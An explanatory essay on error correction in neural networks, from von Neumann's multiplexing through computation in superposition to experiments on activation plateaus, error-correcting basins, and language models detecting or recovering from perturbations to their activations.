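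Voting at every step is impractical because each step triples the number of parts. A calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. Von Neumann therefore proposed multiplexing, in which each signal travels on a bundle of *N* lines. The signal counts as 1 if at least 93% of the lines are on, as 0 if at most 7% are on, and as a failure otherwise.

Stages that do the logic alternate with stages that restore the signal. A logic stage can add the errors of its inputs, so two bundles that each have 4% of their lines wrong may produce one with 8% wrong. The restoring stage shuffles the lines and takes majority votes among groups of three. If the voting parts work, this reduces the share of wrong lines from 8% to 1.8%.

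For a version built from a single type of gate, von Neumann calculated that *p* must be below 1.07%. With *p* = 0.5%, the probability that an operation fails is 2.7% for bundles of 1,000 lines and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for bundles of 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time, though not necessarily unreasonable for a nervous system.

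A restoring stage has to push signals towards at least two different levels because, as von Neumann points out, pushing them all towards one level would destroy the information they carry. So a layer that shrinks errors is not necessarily correcting them, since it may shrink the differences between inputs just as much. Voting also requires largely independent errors, so the restoring stage shuffles the lines.

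### Noise on perfect hardware

Modern chips fail far too rarely for a network of a few dozen layers to need von Neumann's methods. But a network can produce noise even if every calculation is exact. One source is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in small trained networks. In superposition, the directions that represent features overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little to the reading of every other.

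Suppose feature *i* has the value *f*_i and the direction *w*_i, a vector of length 1. The activation vector is *h* = Σ *f*_i *w*_i, and the natural way to read feature *k* is to take the dot product of *h* with *w*_k:

*w*_k · *h* = *f*_k + the sum over other features *i* of *f*_i (*w*_i · *w*_k)

The sum is called interference. In *d* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.022 for *d* = 2,000. Suppose 20 features are active, each with the value 1. Their overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference is typically √20 × 0.022 ≈ 0.1. An absent feature then has a readout of about 0 ± 0.1, and a present one about 1 ± 0.1. If all 20 overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be 0.45.

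Interference occurs even in an undisturbed network, so it is not an error in the sense used so far. But a mechanism that removes interference should also remove a small outside disturbance that changes the readings in a similar way.

### What a threshold can remove

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, clean up values with a function made of two ReLUs, where ReLU(*x*) is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise:

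round(*x*) = 3 [ReLU(*x* − 1/3) − ReLU(*x* − 2/3)]

The correction function turns every value below 1/3 into 0 and every value above 2/3 into 1, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.93 becomes 1. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it triples any change in its input. Its gain is therefore 0 for small errors and 3 for errors that move a value into this middle range. Von Neumann's voting curve has a similar shape, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

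A purely linear step cannot correct the errors that arise when features share a dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A ReLU can recover either feature whenever the other is absent. This recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, whereas any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

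A threshold prevents false features only if few features are active at once. Suppose the layer with 2,000 dimensions represents 100,000 features and treats any reading above 0.5 as present. With 20 active features, the typical interference is 0.1, a fifth of the threshold. If the interference follows a normal distribution, a false feature then appears on only about 3% of inputs. With 40 active features, the typical interference rises to 0.14, and about 20 false features appear on every input.

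In that second case, 99.98% of the readings are still right, so an average error rate would look excellent. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes a more extreme example, in which a layer fails on most inputs even though its expected share of errors is below 10⁻²¹.

### Many layers without a threshold

Interference starts to grow when layers read features and write the results in new directions. Storing features in the residual stream does not increase it, because the stream carries the same vector forward.

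Suppose a layer reads all 100,000 features and writes every reading, noise included, for the next layer to use. The next layer's readings then contain interference from 100,000 small errors instead of from 20 active features. This interference has a typical size of √100,000 × 0.1 × 0.022, or about 0.7. One layer later it is about 5, and the signal of size 1 is lost. Each layer multiplies the noise by √(*m*/*d*), which is about 7 here, where *m* is the number of features. If each layer applies a threshold before it writes, only the 20 active features contribute, and the interference returns to 0.1.

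*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a forum post on fitting many small networks into a larger one, derives a similar factor. If *T* networks of width *d* share a network of width *D*, errors would grow by about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer. The post corrects an earlier version of the construction, in which errors grew too much over several layers. In the new version, ReLUs hold a neuron at zero if only inactive networks use it, which keeps most of the noise from reaching the next layer.

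### Computing with overlapping features

Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can do logic on such features through many layers. Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of *m* features, each either 0 or 1. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, which outputs ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), so it needs about *m*²/2 neurons.

The construction needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron responds when at least two features in its subset are on. To find A AND B, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1.

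The error comes from other features that share neurons with A and B. Suppose 50 neurons are connected to both A and B, and two of them are also connected to C. If B and C are on but A is off, those two neurons output 1, so the average over the 50 neurons is 0.04 instead of 0. With a fixed number of active features, these errors are on the order of 1/√*d*, up to logarithmic factors.

A second layer of ANDs would start from inputs that already contain these errors, and in a chain of such layers the errors could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore place a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It works in three steps:

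1. It assigns each feature a random set of neurons, each with a random sign.
2. It reads every feature and adds the reading, with the assigned sign, to the feature's neurons.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

If the noise in a neuron's total is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. The remaining error is small, comes from overlaps between the features' new sets of neurons, and does not depend on the size of the old error.

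This condition also limits the number of features. When few features are active, each neuron receives readings from about *m*/√*d* features. If each reading has an error of about 1/√*d* with a random sign, the errors add up to √(*m*/√*d*)/√*d*. This total stays below a constant only if *m* is at most on the order of *d*^1.5, which is about 89,000 for *d* = 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise attributes this limit to how much error the correction step is guaranteed to tolerate.

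The resulting theorem concerns a logic circuit with *m* features per layer and *L* layers, where *L* can be any polynomial in *m*. The circuit must be *s*-sparse, meaning that at most *s* features are on in the input and after every layer. Then there is a network of depth 2*L* and width

*d* = Õ(*m*^(2/3) *s*²)

from which one can read every output of the circuit with a small error, for all but a negligible fraction of the *s*-sparse inputs. The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

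Sparsity is the most demanding assumption. Ignoring the factors that Õ omits, the construction needs *m*^(2/3)*s*² neurons, which is fewer than one per feature only when *m* is greater than *s*⁶. With 20 active features, that requires more than 64 million features. With only a million features, the width would be 10,000 × 400, or 4 million neurons, which is four per feature. A trained network might do better, because the formula describes one construction that is easy to analyse.

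### The limit on any network

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network needs at least about √(*m* log *m*) neurons to compute *m* features of this kind. The proof uses a counting argument, which is simplest for the task of rearranging *m* features into a given order. There are *m*! possible orders, and a network of fixed design needs different weights for each, so its weights must be able to hold at least log₂(*m*!) bits. For 1,000 features, that is about 8,500 bits.

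In general, the number of bits needed to compute *m* features grows as *m* log *m*. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. A version of the bound holds for networks that make some mistakes, and it does not depend on the activation function. Storing *m* features can take as few as log *m* neurons, so computing with them takes far more neurons than storing them.

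Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches this limit, with about √*m* log *m* neurons. It computes every output exactly, so any number of stages can be chained without passing on errors. However, it assumes a small, fixed number of active features. Extending it to *v* active features makes the network larger by a factor of about *v* 2^v log *m*, which is over 20 million for *v* = 20.

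The lower bound also limits redundancy, because a network that computes nearly as many features as its weights allow has few weights left for backups. Adler and Shavit similarly conclude that a model can be compressed only so far without losing some of what it computes.

### From possible networks to trained ones

These results show that deep computation in superposition is possible with error correction. The argument that correction is also necessary is that interference grows as layers keep computing with many overlapping features, so something non-linear has to remove it before it swamps the signal. This does not require separate layers, since Adler and Shavit's stages produce clean outputs themselves.

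None of this shows that trained networks work this way, and even small ones are hard to interpret. For example, one trained network seemed to compute 100 functions of rarely active inputs with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage over a simple baseline, which computes only 50 of the functions, to noise that mixed other inputs into the training targets. Without that noise, the network did no better than the baseline.

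*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then used a training objective that penalises large errors more heavily. The new network spread each function over a few neurons, much as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. It is still unknown whether anything like their correction layers appears in deeper networks. *Circuits in Superposition 2* points out that the largest errors appear only from the second layer on, so a network with one layer of computation would be a poor place to look.

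Transformers also differ from the networks in these proofs, which have no residual stream. In a transformer, a late layer can read a feature directly from the layer that first wrote it, so noise builds up only along chains where each step uses the result of the one before. If most of these chains are short, a transformer may need little correction. To correct an error, a layer has to add a vector that cancels the noise or write a clean copy of the feature in another direction.

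Hänni and colleagues also assume in their proofs that features are either on or off. Rounding works because every value between 0 and 1 must be a mistake. If a feature can take any value, such as a degree of confidence, 0.93 may be exactly right, and rounding it to 1 would introduce an error. Hänni and colleagues consider it plausible that such features are common in real networks. A network with such features could still filter out weak interference from absent features, but it could not restore the exact values of those that are present.

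## Do language models correct small errors in their activations?

If a network filters out small disturbances along with interference, a growing disturbance should hardly change the output at first, then change it quickly once the disturbance is too strong to filter. Researchers have looked for this pattern in language models by gradually pushing an activation away from its normal value.

### Moving one activation towards another

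The basic experiment uses two texts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The experimenter records the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, which gives a vector *A* for the first text and *B* for the second. The experimenter then runs the model on the first text but replaces *A* with

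*A* + *α*(*B* − *A*)

At *α* = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at *α* = 1 it comes entirely from the other text. For each value in between, the experimenter measures the distance *d*(*α*) between the final hidden state and its value in the undisturbed run. If the rest of the network were linear, the graph of *d*(*α*)/*d*(1) against *α* would be a straight line from 0 to 1.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran this pair of texts through Qwen2-0.5B in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. The final state hardly changed at first, changed sharply partway through, and then hardly changed again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. When the two texts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the graph was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions, and that texts with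 similar meanings tend to share one. A straight line fits this conclusion because the graph shows distance as a fraction of *d*(1), which should be small if both texts lie in the same region.

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the jump was steeper in larger models. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. They sharpened during training, though the sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Models therefore learn the plateaus, which the architecture alone does not produce. The regions are also large. Moving from one text to another typically crosses a single boundary, while hundreds or thousands of the gates in the model's last MLP change sign.

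In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2 small's activations in random directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured the change in the output by KL divergence. With real activations, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. There was no such plateau with artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

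Rotating an activation by 40° creates a large error, 2 × sin 20° = 0.68 times as long as the activation itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical length of 56 for activations at the same layer and an average distance of 40 between two of them. The error would then be about 38 long, nearly as large as the distance between the activations of two unrelated texts. The flat stretches caused by rounding are smaller by many orders of magnitude.

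Giglemiani and colleagues also tested which properties an activation needs to have a plateau. They built artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, each meant to represent one feature. In one version, they replaced every direction in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. In another, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest direction and the others. The second version came closer to real activations, but its plateaus were still weaker. Either plateaus depend on relationships between features that this method doesn't reproduce, or the SAE's directions are not quite the features that the model uses.

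### The role of the MLPs

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, plateaus form gradually as each layer after the disturbance flattens the curve a little more and makes the jump steeper. The effect depends mostly on the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement, although early layers contribute somewhat more than late ones.

The plateaus seem to come mainly from the MLPs. Holding the output of every MLP at its average over the whole interpolation removes them completely, whereas doing the same to the attention layers changes the curves only slightly. Attention could produce plateaus in principle, because once a token's attention score is far above or below the others, the softmax keeps its weight close to 1 or 0 and further changes in the score have little effect. Normalisation does not seem to be essential, since the plateaus are almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large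 that works without it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to MLPs, based on experiments with newer models.

None of this shows that the MLPs remove the error. Suppose the disturbance has length 10 and the final states of the two texts are 300 apart. If no later layer responds to the disturbance, the residual stream carries it to the end at full size, but the curve still looks flat because 10 is only about 3% of 300. Plateaus are also compatible with rounding errors that grow from layer to layer, as long as those errors stay small compared with the distance between texts.

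To remove an error, an MLP has to respond to it by adding a vector that points the opposite way. In GPT-2 Large, the MLPs are least sensitive to their inputs on the plateaus and most sensitive at the boundary. This fits ignoring errors better than cancelling them, though the MLPs still have some sensitivity on the plateaus and may cancel part of an error there. Ignoring an error can protect the computation just as well, as long as later layers use newly computed features instead of the disturbed ones.

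Some layers oppose what earlier layers have added, even when nobody disturbs the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine between these vectors averaged about −0.2 and was sometimes as low as −0.4. If both vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that each layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one added. Models learn this during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but the first signs had appeared by 21%.

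When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's reversal of it changed roughly in proportion. This should dampen an error in the size of that contribution. But the reversal also happens in undisturbed runs, where there is no error to correct, and they interpret it as one layer proposing features and the next rejecting those that do not fit. The reversal also can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it.

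### What is a fair random direction?

If a model treats features specially, pushing an activation along a feature should have more effect than pushing it equally far in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this without knowing the features by pushing from one real activation towards another, a direction that should consist of a few hundred features. The output changed sooner than when they pushed towards an artificial activation. Over 1,000 pushes of each kind, Giglemiani and colleagues found that the final state changed fastest at an average distance of 20.6 when the target was real and 26.2 when it was artificial.

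The result depends heavily on the choice of random directions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose 90% of the variance in a 768-dimensional stream lies in 50 dimensions. A plain random vector has only 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those dimensions, so the part of it that lies there is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. A push in such a direction would seem harmless mainly because most of it is in dimensions where activations hardly vary. Heimersheim and Mendel avoided this problem by giving their artificial activations the same mean and covariance as real ones.

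The earlier experiments had another flaw. Each direction was the target activation minus the original, so moving along it removed the original while adding the target. Halfway to the target, every feature of the original had lost half its strength. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) removed this effect by using the difference between two other activations as the direction. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, over about 2 million tokens, these directions changed the output less than the old ones. Directions from real activations now had only slightly more effect than directions from artificial activations with the same covariance, but both still had more effect than plain random directions.

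Heimersheim then added a note to the original report, expressing less confidence in the result about directions. It is not obvious why the subtraction would favour real targets, since both kinds of direction included it. The finding that real activations have plateaus does not depend on this comparison, because that finding concerns the push's starting point rather than its direction.

Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) imperfect reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than a plain random error of the same size. This had led researchers to suspect a defect in SAEs. But reconstruction errors mostly don't have unusually large effects when compared with a better baseline, random errors that have the covariance of real activations. The result varies by layer.

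### Two features at once

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rely less on random baselines and compare pushes along two candidate features with pushes along mixtures of the two. If a network filters each feature separately, a push along a mixture should have less effect than a push of the same length along either feature alone.

Suppose the network ignores any feature whose reading is below 0.8. A push of length 1 along feature A raises A's reading to 1, which is above the threshold. A push of length 1 halfway between A and B raises both readings to only 0.71, so the network ignores both. Without such thresholds, the response might depend only on the length of the push, and the halfway push would then have as much effect as a push along either feature.

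Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the response as a function of

*w*₁|*a*|^p + *w*₂|*b*|^p

where *a* and *b* are the parts of the push along the two directions, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. The plateau ends when this sum reaches a fixed level. To make the comparison simple, suppose that a push of length 1 along either direction alone is just enough. An even mixture of length *r* has *a* = *b* = *r*/√2, so it ends the plateau when 2(*r*/√2)^p = 1, which gives

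*r* = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With *p* = 2, *r* is exactly 1, and an even mixture needs the same length of push as either feature alone. With *p* = 2.4, *r* is 1.06, so the mixture needs a 6% longer push. As *p* goes to infinity, *r* approaches √2 and the extra length approaches 41%, which is the case of completely separate thresholds. The push in the experiments is a rotation, so the sine of its angle replaces its length. If each feature alone ends the plateau at 30°, an even mixture ends it at 30° with *p* = 2 and at 32° with *p* = 2.4.

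An exponent of 2 is too low for a network that has to protect more features than it has dimensions, because it makes the model's sensitivity to a mixture of features an average of its sensitivities to the parts. If two features have sensitivities of 4 and 1, an even mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5, so the model would react more to this meaningless mixture than to the weaker feature. Making all the sensitivities equal doesn't help, because the model would then be equally sensitive to every direction.

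Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, which had plateaus even though Janiak and colleagues had mentioned Gemma models as an exception to their results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the layer-2 activation at the last token of each of 30 short web texts and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. They counted the plateau as broken when this change reached half the maximum change that the less effective of the two directions could produce alone.

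They tested three kinds of candidate features. The first were contrastive directions, which are differences between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered 33 concepts, including wealth, tense, French and Python. The second were the 33 SAE directions that were most active in a sample of text. The third came from a search for directions with the greatest effect on later layers.

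The strictest of the three kinds of control averages the differences between randomly paired texts, so it resembles a contrastive direction in every way except that the differences share no concept. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
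| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| Search for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the formula for *r*. The candidate features differ from the controls, but the effect is much smaller than the 41% that separate thresholds would produce.

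### How solid is the exponent?

The result for contrastive directions also held in five more models: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of change. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout.

As a further control, they gradually rotated each direction in 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards a random one. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This suggests that the method probably doesn't produce high exponents for every pair of directions, and that imperfect candidate directions lead to underestimates of the exponent.

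They then applied the method to a toy network with known features. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which two of 4,096 to 16,384 features are active. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, and it was highest when the network had the most features per neuron. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features, it was 2.3 to 2.6. A language model with a measured exponent of 2.3 could therefore have a much higher exponent for its real features.

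The effect could also be weak. The toy network's connections are random, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tuned only two scaling factors. The network's activation function includes a cube, which suppresses small values, so some preference for pure features is built in. The toy network confirms that the method can detect error correction, but it cannot rule out other causes of a high exponent.

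Another possible cause is that two directions partly cancel each other's effects in later layers. Suppose the response has no thresholds and the effects of two equally potent directions have a cosine of −0.11. An even mixture then needs a 6% longer push, the same as with *p* = 2.4. The mean estimated exponent could exceed 2 even if positive and negative cosines were equally common. If half of the pairs had a cosine of −0.2 and half had 0.2, the estimated exponents would be about 2.95 and 1.58, with a mean of 2.27.

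The medians are safer in this respect, and they support the result. They are 2.30 for contrastive directions, 2.19 for SAE directions and 2.02 for random ones. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this directly. If cancellation explains an exponent above 2, the reversal would turn it into reinforcement and push the exponent below 2, whereas separate thresholds should keep it above 2 either way.

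A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found ones that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Robustness, or a return to normal?

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's original report objected that the results would follow without superposition if the model behaved correctly and represented features as directions. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction still seemed necessary, though it need not be the kind that the theory of superposition describes.

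Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two other explanations of plateaus. Models may have learned to be robust without correcting anything. Plateaus may also be a by-product of making clear decisions, because a model that has to choose between "quiet" and "a" as the next word benefits from giving the same answer over a wide range of inputs. The second explanation would still have to account for why pure features have more effect than mixtures, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard as evidence of special treatment whatever causes the plateaus.

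The other possibility is that later layers return a disturbed activation to the region where normal activations lie. This need not involve individual features. If normal activations occupy only a small part of the available space, perhaps a curved surface, then most random disturbances move an activation out of that region, and returning it would remove much of the error.

Finlayson and colleagues provide the best evidence for such a return. They inserted artificial activations, with the same mean and covariance as real ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Real activations generally grow longer from layer to layer. The artificial ones shrank in many layers, so those layers must have added vectors pointing partly against them. This is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at nearly the normal rate.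 Finlayson and colleagues infer that these activations had moved into a more natural region.

They also rotated activations from one text towards another and measured how much a block of layers expanded small differences along the path. Between two real activations, they found a barrier where differences expanded more than in the basins on either side. Pairs of artificial activations lacked this barrier and generally shared a basin. Correcting every activation towards a single basin would erase the differences between texts, which is also why von Neumann's restoring stage needs at least two levels.

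The basins also affect what the model writes. To make Llama switch from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues chose how strongly to push each activation so that it landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text, the most probable next token was in a language other than Chinese 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement suggests that the basins are more than a pattern in the measurements.

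I think this is good evidence that layers act differently on abnormal activations, but weaker evidence that they correct errors. An artificial activation has no correct value to return to. Its growth rate is a single number, which can become normal even if the activation represents nothing sensible. A perturbed real activation could also return to a normal region but in the wrong basin, and the model would then give a fluent answer to a different text.

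### How to tell these explanations apart

The most direct test is to follow the error itself through the layers. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, divide the error after a group of layers into a part along the original error *e* and a part *r* at right angles to it:

*e*′ = (1 + *q*)*e* + *r*

*q* is 0 if the layers leave the original error unchanged and −1 if they remove it completely. The gain is √((1 + *q*)² + *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the length of *r* relative to *e*. For example, if *q* is −0.4 and *ρ* is 0.8, the layers remove 40% of the original error but add enough perpendicular error to keep the total length the same, so the gain is 1 and doesn't reveal the correction.

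Hu and colleagues applied this to rewritten exam questions, which cause larger and more complicated errors than a small push. In Qwen3-32B, when a rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one, the error's extra growth was mostly sideways. They also tried to repair such failures by adding a vector to the output of one attention layer. A vector based on the original question, with the answers in the same order, repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random vectors of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts. They found no single direction that restores the right answer for every input, so a built-in correction mechanism would have to depend on the text.

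Nobody has yet reported *q* and *ρ* for pushes that stay within a plateau. If layers only ignore small errors, both should be near 0. If layers remove errors, *q* should approach −1 over successive layers, and the disturbed activation should end up close to its value in the undisturbed run. If it instead ends up near some other normal activation, that would indicate that the layers returned it to normal without correcting the error.

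Testing mixtures of features can help show whether a model corrects each feature separately or returns activations to the normal region. Some combinations, such as French and the past tense, are common in real text, while others hardly ever occur. If the model filters each feature separately, weak mixtures should have less effect than pure features, whether the combination is common or rare. If it only removes what is abnormal, it should suppress rare combinations more than common ones.

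It is also unclear whether plateaus are related to superposition. Researchers could train small networks with different numbers of features per neuron and see whether the exponent rises with that number, as it did in the toy network with random connections. They would then need to disable the suspected correction and check whether interference builds up in later layers. Finding a clean copy of a feature after an MLP would not be enough, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, even random MLPs can make many combinations of features readable, whether or not any later layer uses them.

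## How does a language model behave when its internals are disturbed?

A model can report a disturbance only if later layers leave some trace of it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report one. They gave each of eight open-weight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two sentences, disturbed the model's activations on one of them, and asked which sentence it was.

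They disturbed the output of every attention layer and MLP at every token of the chosen sentence, using either Gaussian noise or dropout. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each value. Dropout sets each value to zero with probability *p* and divides the others by 1 − *p*, so that the average stays the same. A value *x* then has an average squared error of *x*²*p*/(1 − *p*). The error vector is therefore about √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) times as long as the correct output vector. When *p* is 0.5, they are the same length.

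Without a disturbance, most models were right half the time, as expected from guessing. With a strong enough disturbance, all eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. Most still reached 90% when the sentence had only three tokens.

A disturbance might make a model choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues tested for this with easy questions about content, such as which of two sentences was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 50%. The table gives the highest dropout rate at which each model could not locate the disturbance, and the highest at which it still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. The error lengths were calculated with the formula above.

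| Model | Highest rate not located | Error length | Highest rate with easy questions intact | Error length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
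| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 2.48 |

Every model has a range of disturbance strengths in which it can both locate the disturbance and answer the easy questions. Within that range, the network tolerates the error without erasing it, since some trace has to reach the position where the model answers. Below the range, the error may die out, as it might on an activation plateau, or leave a trace too weak to determine the answer. The upper limits are lenient because the easy questions only require the model to tell animals from cities.

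Another simple explanation is that the disturbance makes a sentence less probable under the model, and the model then picks the less probable of the two sentences. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this by using the same sentence twice and disturbing the second copy. For most models, the disturbance made that copy more probable, so low probability can't be the general explanation.

### Detecting a disturbance and reporting it

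Judging a single sentence is harder with nothing to compare it to. When Fornasiere and colleagues gave models one sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied, no model said "yes" to more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the strongest settings in each model's range, most models said "yes" at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. When the right answer to an unrelated question was "no", no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, so the disturbance did not just make them say "yes" to any question.

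These rates are good for an experiment in which disturbances are common, but a detector with these rates would not be a useful alarm for hardware faults. If one sentence in a thousand were disturbed, and a model detected 95.9% of these and raised a false alarm on 12.6% of the rest, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real. These experiments also disturbed every layer at every token of a sentence, whereas a typical soft error changes one number.

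Olmo3.1-32B rarely reported a disturbance in a single sentence, although it could almost perfectly identify which of two sentences contained one. The checkpoints its developers published from throughout training help to explain this difference. For most of pretraining, the model located disturbances with close to chance accuracy. It improved only in the last checkpoints, well after it could answer easy questions about content. The finished base model located disturbances well but answered at random when asked whether there was one. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered "yes" more often when the disturbance was stronger. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then made "yes" answers less frequent, including for questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. So the later training changed the model's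 tendency to answer "yes" without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

The ability to locate a disturbance therefore comes from learning to predict text, even though none of the models was trained with dropout or noise, according to their technical reports. Nobody knows how it arises. Models located the disturbance slightly better when it affected only the first third of the layers rather than all of them, perhaps because the later layers could process its trace undisturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that models track how far activations lie from the region where they normally occur. They did not test this, but it would fit the evidence that layers treat abnormal activations differently.

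Two of the models could identify the type of disturbance to some extent. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly chose "jitter" for the strongest noise 86.7% of the time. With about 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", neither Qwen3-32B nor Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar pattern. The activations could contain this information because dropout leaves many exact zeros and noise leaves almost none, but it is unclear how a model connects that difference to the right word without any examples that pair the two.

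The models may only be detecting that a sentence is hard to read, whatever the reason. An experimenter could test this by pairing a normal sentence whose activations are disturbed with a garbled sentence whose activations are not. If models then chose the garbled sentence as the perturbed one, they would be using "perturbed" to mean little more than "unclear". Fornasiere and colleagues always asked the models about the disturbance, so their results don't show that a model uses this information when nobody asks.

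### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Models sometimes react to a disturbance without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed models by steering them, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer for every token the model generates. The vector was a sparse autoencoder's direction for a concept unrelated to the question the model was answering. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the steering continued.

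The main experiment used 38 questions that asked for an explanation. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the answers, splitting them into separate attempts at each explicit restart. Of 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% contained a restart, and 3.8% contained one that led to a better attempt. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart.

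These rates count only recoveries that the model announces, not answers that drift back to the topic without comment. They also depend on steering strength, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering produces repetitive text from which the model cannot recover. Adding a single instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts still led to an improvement, so the instruction mainly made the model try more often.

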